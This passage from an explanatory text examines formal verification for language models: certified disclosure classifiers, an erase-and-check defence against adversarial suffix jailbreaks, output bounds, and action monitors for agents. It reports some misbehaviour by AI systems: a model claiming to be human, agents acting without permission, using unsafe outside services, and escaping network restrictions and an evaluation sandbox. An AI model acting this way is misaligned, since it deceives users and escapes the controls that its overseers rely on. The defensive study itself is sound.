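Here e turns the sentence into numbers, f is the classifier, and u turns its output back into an answer. The verifier checks only f. For a controller, e may only rescale feet and radians, which an engineer can reverse. For text, e is itself a network, with 22 million parameters in the smallest version that Casadio and colleagues tried. Nobody can reverse it to list the sentences in a box in e's output space, and most points in the box correspond to no sentence.

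An encoder can also put a sentence in the wrong place. "You a chump", a variant of an ordinary insult, landed in a box meant to contain only questions about being a robot. A proof for such a box guarantees that the classifier misclassifies that sentence. This seems to be rare, since in the worst case 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a sentence from the wrong class, and none of the medical boxes did. The rate would probably rise if researchers could verify larger boxes.

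The sentences used to draw the boxes are a bigger worry. The language model Vicuna rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" and "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period." Casadio and colleagues had two people judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One judge thought that 78% of Vicuna's versions of the robot questions kept the right label, and the other thought 70%. The judges' agreement on labels was 0.29 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from the task, since it is unclear whether "what is your favorite food" calls for a disclosure. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification.

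Even so, the classifier is useful. When Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to disclose that it was a language model whenever somebody asked, it did so unreliably and claimed to be human at least five times. A trained classifier did much better, and they suggest putting one in front of a large model to send sensitive questions to a fixed, rule-based reply. Most of the improvement comes from the training. The proof adds a guarantee that the filter will catch every sentence whose vector falls in a verified box.

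The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP comes from the same work. Ladner and colleagues describe 1,080 queries of this type, each with a 20-second limit. The benchmark represents each sentence as 30 numbers. The tools prove properties of how a filter classifies a question, while the law is about what the chatbot says in reply.

### Certificates against added tokens

Attackers can often get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse by adding a string of nonsense to the end. In one set of attacks, 20 extra tokens cut the share of harmful prompts that GPT-3.5 handled correctly to as little as 16%. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a defence with a guarantee that needs no neural network verifier. It relies on a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe:

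1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

The procedure runs a safety filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, with up to d tokens removed from the end, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is P itself, so the procedure flags the altered prompt too. This holds for a filter of any size and however the attacker chooses the tokens. An engineer can measure how many harmful prompts the guarantee covers by running the filter on unaltered ones. On a standard set of harmful prompts, a filter made by instructing the language model Llama 2 flagged 92%, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the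 job, flagged 100%.

The work grows quickly when the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. These are the numbers of shortened versions to check for a prompt that arrives with 100 tokens, when d is 20:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens this way. They also offer faster methods for everyday use, which check only some of the versions and provide no certificate.

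The certified share doesn't fall as d grows, but false alarms can become more common. Deleting words from the end of the harmless question "How do I make a bomb disposal robot for the school play?" eventually leaves "How do I make a bomb". With up to 20 deletions from the end, the procedure still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Testing on safe prompts is necessary because a filter that flags every prompt has a perfect certificate.

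Token counting works here because the attack only adds tokens, so deleting them can undo it, and because the guarantee covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to disguise safe requests as harmful ones. But "dangerous" still means whatever the filter flags. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, the original prompt may not be among the shortened versions that the filter checks. The certificate also covers only how the filter labels the prompt, not what the model writes in response to a prompt that passes.

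### Bounds on what the model writes

Some limits on an answer are easy to state. Suppose a chatbot must never name a dose, and an engineer defines a violation as a number followed by "mg". A language model's next-token probabilities make it possible to bound how often this happens for a given prompt. Suppose that, for a question about painkillers:

- The answer begins "Sorry" with probability 0.90, and in 98% of those cases it ends after a fixed refusal.
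- The answer begins "Take" with probability 0.09, and in 70% of those cases the next words are "400 mg".
- All other beginnings together have probability 0.01.

At least 0.09 × 0.70 = 6.3% of answers break the rule. At least 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% are complete and comply with it, so at most 11.8% can break it. Exploring more continuations narrows the gap between these bounds, as splitting boxes did for the loan network's rejection rate. The calculation depends on no later token being able to undo a dose once it has appeared. "Harmful" lacks this property, because an answer can open with a dangerous claim and then refute it.

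An engineer can enforce a ban on a text pattern, such as digits followed by "mg", by giving probability zero to any token that would complete it. This guarantees that the pattern never appears, but the model can still write "four hundred milligrams". Adding more patterns makes the rule stricter, but it still doesn't define medical advice.

In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues published another kind of certificate for language models, based on sampling. They certify bias over prompts that differ only in the group of people mentioned, which resembles the individual fairness check on a credit network. For comprehension, they generate questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, so the right answers are known in advance, much as they are with the ACAS Xu lookup table.

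If a model answers 48 of 50 randomly drawn questions acceptably, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 86.3% to 99.5%. Like any sampling bound, it holds only for the distribution the questions were drawn from. Certifying a model for bias also requires a person or program to judge each answer, so the certificate depends on that judge.

### Rules on what an agent does

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by opening files, running programs or sending messages. Actions are easier to specify than sentences because the computer already represents them precisely. Suppose a lender uses an agent to process loan applications, and all the files it needs are in one folder. The rule is

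for every file action a, the file that a reaches lies in /applications

A small program called a monitor can check each action a language model agent requests before the computer carries it out. If the agent can open files only through the monitor, a rule about which files it may open holds whatever the model writes, so nobody has to analyse the model's billions of parameters. Ordinary software verification can prove the monitor correct.

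The path "/applications/../salaries" begins with the permitted folder but leads out of it, because ".." means "go up one level". The monitor must check the file that the path actually reaches.

Rules can also cover sequences of actions. Suppose the agent may not send messages outside the company once it has opened a file of credit reports. The monitor needs to remember only whether this has happened:

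| Action | Credit reports already opened? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open an application form | No | Allow |
| Ask the applicant for a missing page | No | Allow |
| Open the credit reports | No | Allow |
| Thank the applicant for the missing page | Yes | Block |

The last message contains nothing confidential, but the monitor treats anything the agent writes after reading the reports as potentially confidential. Like interval arithmetic, this method is safe because it overestimates, in this case how much text might be confidential. Tracking which words came from which file would block fewer messages, but a language model mixes everything it has read, so the monitor could rarely establish that a sentence was unaffected by the reports.

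These rules capture only part of "stay within the authorised scope". If the lender tells the agent to "tidy up the applications folder", the monitor can keep the agent out of other folders, but it can't determine whether the lender wanted last year's rejected applications deleted. Requiring approval for every deletion leaves that decision to a person, who will soon tire of answering requests. Blocking every deletion would leave the agent unable to tidy up.

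OpenAI ran into the same trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside services when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing its work instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles. A rule against outside services would prevent some of these unsafe actions, but it would also block services that a user would have approved.

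Even a rule that is easy to write can fail in practice. Digital Trends reports that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and that other agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "No connections outside the test environment" is a clear condition on actions, but the containment meant to enforce it failed. A proof would have had to cover every route out of the environment.

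### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to extend guarantees like these from single actions to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

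The braking car fits this plan, with the stopping-distance equation as its world model. For a language model, the proposal would make the same kind of change that system-level safety made for controllers, replacing "dangerous request" with a statement about harm. The world model would then have to predict what people do with an answer.

Andrew Dickson objects to hopes of this sort in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, he argues, and a strong guarantee about the physical world would need models and measurements far more detailed than anybody has for the threats that matter most. A simple inequality shows how much depends on this:

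Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(harm, if the world model is right) + Pr(the world model is wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The total bound is then about 1%, and a better verifier would barely lower it. Bak and Tran's safety proof for ACAS Xu, for example, doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

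Supporters of the proposal can accept the inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues already define their guarantee relative to a world model, and engineers who design bridges depend on models too. People can test and criticise a written model much more easily than the weights of a network. Engineers can also leave a margin for error by having the model cover more than they expect to happen, as a wide perception contract does for a camera.

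Cautious world models work less well for text. The most cautious model of a chatbot's reader assumes that the reader might do anything with any sentence, so a verifier could prove almost no useful answer harmless. A less cautious model needs estimates of how likely readers are to misuse particular information, and there are no equations for that comparable to those for braking.

The proposal is more practical when a separate program can check the language model's output. A model can write a sorting routine together with a proof that it returns the same items in ascending order, and a small proof checker can accept or reject the pair. Nobody has to trust the model or define its goal. The lender could likewise ask a language model to design a new loan network and accept the design only if a verifier proves that more savings never lower the score.

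Dickson's objection has little force in these cases, because both the specification and the proof are about symbols. It applies fully to the question about painkillers and wine. Whether an answer does harm depends on the health of the reader's liver, the dose they have already taken and whether they follow the advice, but the chatbot receives only the question.
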